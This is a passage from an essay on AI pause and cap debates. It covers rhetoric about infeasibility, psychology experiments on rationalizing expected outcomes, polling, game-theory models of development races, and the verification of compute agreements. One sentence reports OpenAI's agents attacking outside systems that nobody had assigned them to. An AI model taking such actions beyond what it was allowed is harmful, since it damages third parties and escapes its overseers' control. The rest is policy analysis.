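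Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept much more of the case for concern. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take self-improvement seriously, though they report that expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers leading AI agents produced in their tests. Their main argument is that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects on society. It develops an argument Narayanan and Kapoor made in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). AI might greatly speed up the search for new drugs, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. On this view, a cap on capability restrains something that is not the main bottleneck. Kapoor and colleagues would rather reform institutions and make society more resilient.

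Their example shows how bottlenecks delay benefits, but harm can often bypass them. A cyberattack, unlike a new drug, doesn't need a regulator's approval. OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems even though nobody had adopted them for that purpose. AI companies also face few of these bottlenecks in their own research, which is where self-improvement would happen.

If institutions adapt slowly, that can equally be a reason to slow AI down and give them more time. Kapoor and colleagues partly accept this, writing that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time". But they oppose relying on it as the main defence, or treating the preservation of existing arrangements as a goal in itself.

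### Telling rejection from exclusion

Rejecting a limit means weighing its costs and benefits and deciding against it, while excluding a limit means setting it aside as impossible without asking whether it would be good. Exclusion can lead to what Bachrach and Baratz called a nondecision. We can again tell the two apart by asking whether the speaker would still object if the limit were achievable.

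Here is how that test sorts eight statements about limits on AI:

| Speaker | Statement | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Booker, May 2023 | There will be no pause, since no existing body could enforce one | Exclusion |
| Altman, May 2023 | Safety standards are better than a six-month stop with no plan for afterwards | Rejection |
| Senator Blumenthal, May 2023 | The world won't wait, so a flat stop would be very worrying | Mixed |
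| O'Shaughnessy, September 2023 | Licences before training would cost a lot and achieve little | Rejection |
| Amodei, August 2025 | A pause is "just not possible" | Exclusion |
| IGP, June 2026 | A pause would not work, and one that did would need worldwide surveillance | Mixed |
| Amodei, September 2026 | A slowdown in 2023 would have bought time that nobody could use | Rejection |
| Sacks, September 2026 | The companies may slow down, but without an antitrust waiver or an approval regime | Rejection of the waiver and the regime |

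An agency with the power to enforce a pause would resolve Booker's objection but not Altman's. Blumenthal is harder to classify because he had a reason to reject a pause by one country but did not mention a joint pause.

Sacks did not reject a slowdown, and he spoke as if superintelligence were a matter of choice. People who count him as an opponent of limits should specify which limits. Amodei appears in the table twice, under different kinds, so the test can classify only what someone said on one occasion. It also can't reveal motives. A busy senator may say "It won't happen" as shorthand for a long list of drawbacks, and a company may argue that limits have drawbacks when it really wants to protect its sales.

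The table also shows a weakness in the third position. The clear rejections on the merits come from two company heads, a policy analyst and a presidential adviser. The two people who could vote on a law, Senators Booker and Blumenthal, gave reasons that depended wholly or partly on feasibility. They had just heard Altman criticise the design of a pause, but neither repeated his criticism. Senators may have found the case on the merits persuasive without saying so. Still, the evidence that experts and executives rejected a pause on its merits is much better than the evidence that legislators did.

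The third position is even weaker for caps, because most of the arguments in this debate are about a temporary stop. Amodei's point about wasted time and Belrose's about a sudden jump have little bearing on a permanent cap, so opposing a pause for those reasons does not show that someone considered a cap.

### When "infeasible" is also a reason

A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* thought the essay moved back and forth between calling a limit on dangerously large models impossible and calling it undesirable, and asked Belrose to choose. According to a note now at the top of the essay, Belrose believes both. In Belrose's view, a worldwide pause that achieved its supporters' goals is unlikely, and it would be harmful even if governments could impose one, because the machinery needed to enforce it would raise the risk of a permanent global tyranny.

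These two objections are connected, because closer government surveillance would make a pause easier to enforce but also less attractive. IGP reasons similarly when it says that a working pause would involve "systematic surveillance and control" of computing worldwide. In such cases "infeasible" means something like "feasible only through measures I would not accept". That is a judgment about merits, and supporters of a pause can answer it by proposing a less intrusive design. Barnett's plan to monitor large data centres, for instance, would be far less intrusive than monitoring every computer, at least for a short halt.

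Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. The first reason is much weaker if China stops as well. The second is a strong argument against a permanent halt but a weaker one against a pause, which would only delay the benefits. The third is the strongest objection to a pause that everyone joins, but it is also the one his critics dispute most.

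Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, therefore wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the offer is serious. Negotiations for an international slowdown would follow. If they failed and China seemed determined to race, developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland accepts that the attempt might fail but thinks governments should find out by trying. However, the early pause would use up some of America's lead before anyone knew how China would respond.

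*Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) criticizes chief executives for talking as if they were passive witnesses to an inevitable danger. That criticism fits Amodei's "just not possible" in 2025 better than his November essay, which says that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He has also said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. One company stopping is much easier than everyone stopping, but in making that promise he at least treats stopping as a choice.

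Calling a pause both infeasible and undesirable can still end the discussion early, because a legislator who is sure of either claim has no need to check the other. It therefore matters whether the speaker has looked into the obstacle. IGP had previously promoted a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks. It found that people knew well enough what such a body needed to do, but that rival states would not commit to it. IGP expects the same of a pause, and says that research on verification might help but would leave the hardest part unsolved. That judgment is based on experience, and a negotiator could test it by asking the states concerned.

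## Whether hearing that AI growth is inevitable changes what people support

Framing experiments can help show whether hearing that AI growth is inevitable changes what people support. Researchers randomly assign people to read messages that present the same issue in different ways, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a difference in answers that is too large to be chance must come from the messages. What senators and executives said about limits on AI is weaker evidence, because it can't show what they would have said if they had thought governments could stop AI growth.

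Some framing experiments reword the same facts. In one from 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. When told that one programme would save 200 of them, 72 percent chose it over a gamble, but only 22 percent chose it when told that 400 would die.

Other experiments vary which facts a message emphasizes. One message might describe the jobs AI could destroy, and another the medicines it could help discover. Both could be true, and a reader may reasonably change her mind after seeing one of them.

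The messages "AI growth will continue whatever anyone decides" and "AI growth depends on what governments decide" differ in more than wording, because they can't both be true. If people who read the first message support a cap less, they may have concluded that a cap wouldn't work, which is reasonable if they believe the message. Or they may have come to like AI growth because they think they are stuck with it. Psychologists call this second response rationalization and have studied it for decades, though mostly on topics such as elections, tuition fees and speed limits.

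### Coming to like what seems likely

In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002), Kay, Jimenez and Jost tested whether people come to like an outcome more when they think it is likely. In the week before the US presidential election of November 2000, they surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each survey began with one of five versions of a forecast from a group of experts, ranging from a win for Al Gore by 51 percent to 43 to a win for George W. Bush by the same margin. People then rated on a nine-point scale how desirable it would be for each man to become president.

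Republicans rated Gore as more desirable when they read that he was likely to win, and Bush as less desirable when they read that he was likely to lose. Democrats showed the same pattern, although the rise in their ratings of Bush fell just short of statistical significance. The 88 people who belonged to neither party did not adjust their ratings. Kay and colleagues concluded that people rationalize an expected outcome only if they care about it.

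An election forecast also shows what other voters think, so these people may just have been agreeing with the majority. To rule this out, Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of a change in tuition. The change was a rise or a cut, and either very large or very small. Students minded a large rise less when it seemed more likely, and found a large cut less attractive when it seemed less likely. The stated chance did not affect how they rated small changes.

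If AI works the same way, people who worry about it but believe that nobody can stop it should gradually come to mind it less, and so have less reason to want a cap. People who don't care much about AI should not change their attitudes. The safety advocates whom Katja Grace described fit this prediction poorly, because they cared intensely and had dismissed the idea of slowing AI down, but kept worrying about extinction.

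The tuition study also shows that people only partly believe the forecasts they read. Kay and colleagues showed the same statements to another 183 students and asked how likely the change was. Raising the stated chance from 20 to 80 percent raised the students' average rating only from 4.3 to 6.0 on a nine-point scale. Voters may similarly discount a chief executive's claim that AI growth is inevitable.

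Both studies were small for such complicated designs. The tuition statement had twelve versions, and only about 17 students read each one. Effects found in small studies tend to be exaggerated, because only a large difference will reach significance. Kay and colleagues also asked whether people liked an outcome, not whether they would support a law to prevent it.

### Certain and uncertain restrictions

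Psychologists also have evidence of the opposite reaction, in which people who are told they can't have something want it more. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people accept a restriction that is definitely coming but resist one that might still fail.

In one experiment, 76 students read that lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group read nothing else. Another also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students told the law was certain liked lower limits more (a standardized effect of 0.26), and those told it was only likely liked them less (−0.18, just short of significance). The effects were larger among frequent drivers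 (0.41 and −0.40), while infrequent drivers hardly reacted.

In a second study, 258 Americans read about the dangers of using a phone while driving. Most also read about a planned ban, either in the United States or in India. Those who thought a US ban was certain said using a phone while driving mattered less to them, while those who thought it was likely but not certain said it mattered more. Reading about a ban in India had neither effect, which suggests that people weren't just inferring from the government's decision that the ban was a good idea.

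The two papers' results differ for outcomes that are likely but not certain. In the tuition study, students found a large rise more acceptable when its chance was 80 percent than when it was 20 percent. In the phone study, people resisted a very likely ban about as much as a somewhat likely one. The difference may be partly because Kay and colleagues had no comparison group without a forecast. Their students may have resented every uncertain rise, but the likelier ones a little less.

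If Laurin and colleagues are right, telling people that AI growth is "inevitable" could have the opposite effect from telling them it is "very likely". People who are convinced that nobody can stop it may come to accept it, while those who think Congress has a small chance of stopping it may become angrier. Many people may not regard the matter as settled, because they hear executives say that AI is coming whatever happens but also hear campaigners demand a ban.

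AI growth also differs from a speed limit in that people may not see it as a restriction. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction. Companies present a new model as letting people do new things, which may make people more likely to accept AI growth than to resist it.

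These studies were also small. The speed-limit study had about 25 people in each group, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. The general pattern is plausible, but the exact effect sizes are unreliable.

### Expecting a change and living with it

Calling AI growth inevitable is a claim about the future, so it matters whether people adjust to a change when they expect it or when it arrives. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, studied this with three real events. San Franciscans surveyed just after the city banned the sale of plastic water bottles viewed the ban more favourably than those surveyed just before.

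The two larger studies followed the same people over time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* lists 248 Canadian smokers in one and 621 Americans in the other. The smokers lived in Ontario, which was about to ban smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. They estimated how much of their smoking they did in such places, then did so again later. Smokers asked again just before the ban did not change their estimates, but those asked after it took effect lowered theirs, as if to convince themselves that they had not lost much.

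*People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study in which Americans gave their views of Donald Trump's presidency twice before his inauguration in January 2017 and once in the three days after it. Their views became more positive once he took office, even among people who had wanted another candidate or who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration. This happened whether or not they said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion of him.

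Laurin accepts that people rationalize changes they expect, as Kay and colleagues found before the 2000 election, but found that they do so more once a change is real. Speeches about the AI of 2030 should therefore have less effect on what people want than the AI they already use. This makes such speeches alone less likely to produce what Lukes called the third dimension of power, in which people never come to want a limit. But an official who wants a limit could still fail to propose it because he thinks it would be useless, and none of these experiments tested that.

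Laurin's result suggests that the public may get used to AI growth one model at a time. If this happens soon after each release, a capability that alarmed people last year will seem normal this year. People would then see a pause at today's level as preserving ordinary life, but a return to last year's level as extreme.

If a cap on AI took effect, some of its opponents would probably get used to it. Laurin argues that polls taken before a policy takes effect overestimate the opposition it will face afterwards. *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* describes a similar pattern in research on same-sex marriage. Attitudes towards gay people were already improving before same-sex marriage became legal, and improved much faster afterwards. People may have had other reasons to change their minds, such as seeing that the predicted harms did not happen.

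### Experiments about AI

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of telling people that AI growth is inevitable. The closest experiments test whether people see AI as something humans control, or how they react to hopeful and gloomy forecasts.

The FrameWorks Institute, an American research group that advises nonprofits on communication, tested 32 messages about AI on 7,867 adults in 2022 and 2023. Most of the messages concerned bias and none concerned inevitability, according to its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Two described the people who choose an AI system's training data, design the system and interpret its results. People who read these messages were less inclined to think that AI doesn't need humans than people who read nothing, by about 4 percent for one message and 6 percent for the other.

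The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that people in its focus groups and interviews who heard that AI has no consciousness stopped describing it as an outside force taking over society and began describing it as a technology humans can control. It recommends the message partly for this reason, but reports that the message also calmed people's fears of AI taking over. This complicates any attempt to counter inevitability framing, because a person who comes to believe that humans control AI may think a pause is more feasible but see less need for one.

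Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran a much larger experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic political statement about AI and automation, some a pessimistic one and some a balanced one, while others read none. All were then asked whether politicians should intervene, and wrote down two arguments for their view. Of those who read no statement, 64 percent wanted intervention. The statements changed the answers by these amounts, in percentage points:

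| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

The pessimistic statement changed the arguments people wrote almost twice as much as it changed their support for intervention, and the optimistic statement raised the share who made pro-market arguments by 8.3 points. A message about inevitability might also change which options people think of more than how they rate options they are given. But some readers may have just repeated what they had read, since the pessimistic statement predicted a decline in jobs. Each statement also combined its forecast with promises of particular policies, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the forecast.

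*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation. The messages made AI look better but did not present it as harder to stop.

Other researchers have varied the policy instead of the forecast. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment on whether people prefer rules that favour safety over innovation, governments over companies, and international agreements over national laws. It also considers whether people who find AI's consequences unpredictable care more about safety. Someone can find AI unpredictable and still think governments could stop it, so perceived unpredictability doesn't measure belief in inevitability either.

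Experiments on rivalry with China are scarce too. In a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, the Center for the Governance of AI (2019) had some respondents read arguments about an arms race with China in military AI. Those who read about the dangers of a race supported cooperating with China more than spending more on military AI, while other groups supported the two about equally. This suggests that hearing about a race doesn't necessarily make people want to win it, at least if they also hear about the risks. But the researchers did not ask about a pause or a cap, and public attitudes may have changed a lot since 2018.

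### Whether one worry crowds out another

O'Sullivan complains that predictions of doom make superintelligence seem certain. Critics also say that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this second claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, while a control group read none.

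The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on views of present harms were inconsistent. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction also thought AI more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, they expected such harms to have a smaller impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. In the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants, the same measure rose by 0.11 points, indistinguishable from no effect.

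Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. This suggests that the public can worry about more than one thing at a time. It doesn't settle whether inevitability framing narrows debate, because people can worry about several harms and still think of only one or two remedies. Committee time is also limited, so legislators can take up far fewer issues than voters can worry about.

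*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) supports the same conclusion with a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. So campaigners who want a slowdown because they fear extinction may have trouble mobilizing the public even if nobody thinks AI growth is inevitable.

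### What polls ask and what they find

Many Americans support a pause on AI when pollsters ask about one, which suggests that talk of inevitability has not stopped the public from considering limits. In 2023 polls, between 51 and 61 percent of Americans supported a pause on AI research and 19 to 25 percent opposed it. Support was lowest when the question was worded more neutrally. In September 2026, half of American adults still wanted to pause advanced AI.

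A pause was about as popular in 2023 as a federal agency to regulate AI, a much milder measure. In January of that year, a Monmouth University poll found 55 percent in favour of an agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, and 41 percent against. Two months earlier, a Harris poll for the research organization MITRE had found that 82 percent supported government regulation of AI in general. The public seems to like regulation most when pollsters leave out the details. Unlike the senators at the 2023 hearings, however, it did not treat a pause as far more extreme than a regulator.

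*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which draws on a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, measured support for a slowdown with statements such as "I support government regulation that slows down AI development." It measured support for a ban with "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans." Another statement proposed a global ban on data centres "large enough to train AI systems that are smarter than humans." People rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

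Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, so the researchers also included a reversed version, "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development." But *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), from the same survey programme, notes that the researchers did not systematically vary the framing of their questions. None of the statements quoted here is about whether a slowdown or a ban is possible, so a respondent who thinks a global ban would be wonderful but will never happen can still strongly agree with a statement supporting one.

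Polls by campaigning groups need more careful reading. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that three-quarters wanted strong regulation and that a majority did not support developing human-level AI until it is proven safe and controllable. That condition makes the position easy to accept, both for people who expect the proof within a year and for people who think it will never come.

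Pollsters can also influence results through the options they list. Daniel Colson, the head of the AI Policy Institute, which polls American voters, told TIME that in his group's surveys "stopping AI development is not seen as an option", but that voters also thought it risky to give companies free rein. When the group offered a third option, development with guardrails, people overwhelmingly chose it. Colson may be right that voters had ruled out stopping AI, but many people choose the middle of three options whatever the subject, and in other polls, majorities supported a pause when asked about it alone.

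High public support combined with so little legislation suggests that any narrowing of the options happens mainly among officials. About half of the public wants a pause, so it is hard to argue that people can no longer imagine one. However, polls measure whether people support an option once they hear it, and those who do may never think of it themselves or raise it in a conversation or a letter to a senator.

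Officials may also ignore public support because it is shallow. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, almost 43 percent of people said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3 percent signed when given a link at the end of the survey. A senator who knows this could drop a popular limit without believing that AI growth is inevitable, because few voters would punish him for it. Surveys of officials would help explain such decisions. American local officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023 mostly supported government oversight of AI, but many felt they knew too little to make decisions about it. That could leave them dependent on whoever explains AI to them, much as Leach argued about senators.

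### The missing experiment

A fairly simple experiment could test this directly. One group would read that AI capability will keep growing whatever governments and companies decide, and another would read that its growth depends on their decisions. A third group could read nothing about AI's future. The two messages should be equally long, come from the same kind of speaker and describe the same benefits and dangers. Otherwise, a difference in the answers might come from fear or hope, as it might in the experiments on optimistic and pessimistic messages.

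Participants would first list everything they think a government could do about advanced AI. Researchers who did not know which message each person had read would count how many people mentioned a pause, cap, slowdown or ban. The listing has to come before any policy ratings, because a question about a pause would remind people that a pause is an option. Participants would then rate each limit and say how likely they think it is that AI will keep growing. Their answers about growth would show whether they had believed the message.

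If people who read that growth is inevitable list fewer limits than the other group but rate them just as highly, the message has led them to think of fewer options without making those options less attractive. Critics of inevitability framing describe this kind of narrowing. If people list as many limits but rate them lower, the message has lowered their support for limits they still consider. To find out why, the researchers could ask whether people would want each limit if every country kept to it. If ratings rise, people are resisting the message, as the drivers in Laurin and colleagues' study resisted a speed limit that was likely but not certain.

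The number of people required depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that 50 percent of one group supports a pause and 45 percent of the other. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The standard formula is then

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two levels of support. With 0.50 and 0.45, this gives 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560 people per group. Two groups would need 3,120 people, far fewer than Battiston and colleagues recruited. To detect a fall of only 2.6 points, the size of the effect they found for optimistic messages, researchers would need about 5,800 per group.

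Groups of 1,560 would also be large enough for the lists. By the same formula, about 1,350 people per group would be enough to detect the difference if 10 percent of those who read that growth depends on decisions mention a limit and 7 percent of the other group do.

Such an experiment would still have two weaknesses. People have heard for years that AI is coming whatever they do, so reading it once more may have little effect, and a null result would not show that the years of repetition had none. The participants would also be members of the public, while the polls suggest that any narrowing of the options happens among officials. Congress has only 535 voting members, far too few for the experiment even if they all took part. More than four in ten of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators would have to take part, and few surveys of politicians get such a high response rate. Researchers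 could also run the experiment on legislative staff.

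## Whether a technology race can be stopped

People who call AI growth inevitable often mean that developers are in a race that none of them can leave. Whether they can leave depends partly on what each expects the others to do, so believing in a race may help cause one. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can show when this happens.

### Two games

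Suppose you and a rival developer must each decide whether to hold back or continue. The table gives the value of each outcome to you, counting profit, security and the risk of disaster. The values for your rival are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival holds back | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 4 | 0 |
| You continue | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that your rival holds back. Then

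value of holding back = 4p

value of continuing = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Holding back is better for a developer if 4p is more than 2 + p, where p is the chance it gives the other of holding back, so p must be above two thirds. If each developer puts that chance at 60 percent, both continue (2.6 against 2.4). Each gets 2 when it could have had 4, and each sees its rival racing and concludes that it was right to be suspicious. If someone had persuaded both to raise their estimates to 70 percent, neither would have raced. A chief executive who announces that nobody can stop the race lowers these estimates.

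Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Now change one number, so that continuing while your rival holds back is worth 5 instead of 3:

value of continuing = 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p

A developer does better by continuing however likely its rival is to hold back, even if it is certain that the rival will. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which the developers can't solve by talking. They will still race even if both believe that the race is avoidable and would prefer a joint halt.

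A penalty for breaking an agreement can change that. Suppose the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the punishment, is 1.5. That could be a 75 percent chance of losing 2 or a 15 percent chance of losing 10. Continuing is then worth 0.5 + 3p, and holding back is better if p is above one half. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, where the better choice again depends on what each side expects the other to do. If the expected penalty were below 1, continuing would still always be better, and if it were above 2, holding back would be better even if the rival continued.

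Inspections can also help when nobody is willing to punish a cheat, because the other side can resume its own work. Suppose an agreement is meant to last a year and inspectors expose any cheating after three months. The cheat leads for a quarter of the year and then faces an ordinary race, which is worth 5 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.75 = 2.75, less than the 4 it would get by keeping the agreement. The honest developer gets 1.5 instead of 0, so it should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above about 29 percent. If inspectors took longer than eight months, a developer would do better by cheating on a rival that kept the agreement. This calculation assumes that a three-month lead does no lasting damage, which may be false if AI has begun to speed up its own development.

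Talk of inevitability can directly cause a race in a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, it does harm more slowly, because governments that regard the race as unstoppable have little reason to fund research on verification. Without verification, they can't credibly threaten to penalize cheating, so the payoffs don't change and continuing to race remains the sensible choice.

### Which game developers are playing

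*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer to hold back if the other did, because the dangers are so great. Many critics of a moratorium assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country would prefer to race whatever the other did. The American Enterprise Institute, for example, warned that if the United States stopped alone it would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

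Much of this disagreement is about risk. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above, whenever anyone continues, there is some chance of a catastrophe that gives both sides a payoff of −10. If the chance is 5 percent, continuing alone is worth 5 × 0.95 − 10 × 0.05 = 4.25, which still beats a joint halt. At 10 percent it is worth only 3.5, and the game becomes a trust dilemma, though a demanding one in which p has to be above 78 percent. So a government that puts the risk at 10 percent would want to keep an agreement to halt, while one that puts it at 5 percent would not, even if they agreed about everything else.

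*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller model in which two states choose between racing and pausing, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The paper varies how bad the catastrophe would be, how far apart the two states are, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence. Depending on these factors, both states pause, both race, each is willing to pause if it trusts the other, or the leader pauses out of caution and the state behind it sees a chance to overtake. Racing is most likely when the two are almost level, which is discouraging if Chinese developers are close behind American ones.

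Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests. Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one. It is also unsurprising that pausing becomes rational in their model once catastrophe is bad enough. Their list of the conditions under which a moratorium makes sense for a state is more useful, though they acknowledge that those conditions leave only limited room for one now. They think the room is growing because experts and the public see more danger in AI than they used to. But governments' estimates of the danger are the ones that matter. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) report that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September as "fearmongering". Singer thinks China's position may change if its companies start to see evidence of catastrophic risk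 in their own models.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5, but unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, but found no difference. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either.

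In data from 338 people, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose an unsafe move next, and players who were behind tended to take more risks. This looks more like a trust dilemma than a prisoner's dilemma, since people answered caution with caution. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the pattern only after their original predictions had failed, and each player risked only a private setback, not a disaster for everyone. The result is at best weak evidence of how governments would behave.

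### What racing does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition itself can create the danger of a race, which has so far been treated here as a fixed number. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

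A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

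s × e ÷ μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en) and the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en)

If μ is at least as large as en, teams take full precautions and the risk is zero. Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
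|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The direction of the effects is more informative than the exact percentages, which mean little because nobody can measure enmity or μ in the real world. Enmity always increases the danger, and extra teams usually do. Knowing how close rivals are also increases it, because a team that sees a rival just behind it will cut corners to stay in front.

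In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can take greater risks when they know more about each other's progress, which is a problem for verification. Jakub Pachocki's proposal for common limits relies partly on measurements of loss, and if these were published, companies would learn how close their rivals are. An inspector could avoid this by reporting only whether a company had crossed the limit. The model's teams choose how carefully to race but not whether to race, so it can't be used to predict whether a race will happen. Armstrong and colleagues do suggest that teams could agree on more safety than each would choose alone.

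Talk of a race can affect the variables in both models. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the dangers of describing AI as a race and those of an actual race, which include cutting corners on safety. If politicians describe another country as an enemy bent on winning, they probably raise enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' sense. They also make listeners less inclined to expect restraint from that country, which lowers p in a trust dilemma. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that researchers who contributed to a later Cambridge University essay collection similarly warned that talk of an arms race can be self-fulfilling even if it is inaccurate.

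Some of those who describe AI development as a race have something to gain. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes large technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. However, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the language also reflected real changes, such as China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI. If a rival really is racing, a government that avoids saying so may end up holding back alone, which is the worst outcome in both games.

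### Checking known data centres

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that the two countries could make a workable deal without trusting each other, provided each is confident enough that the other is constrained. That confidence has to come from verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared training runs are what the operator says they are, that known data centres are not also doing undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre.

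Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are human: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Governments could start using the human sources fairly soon, although nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that such a state could get round the technical sources until researchers make much more progress.

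*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) judges that countries cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread a training run across many small sites. It also notes that better methods for verifying missiles widened the political options near the end of the Cold War and helped make a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

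The most encouraging recent result is a method for detecting AI training from a data centre's electricity use. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange their results about once a second, so electricity use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Serving customers produces no such rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to track the rhythm even as its speed changes. With five minutes of readings, the method caught at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator did not try to disguise, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

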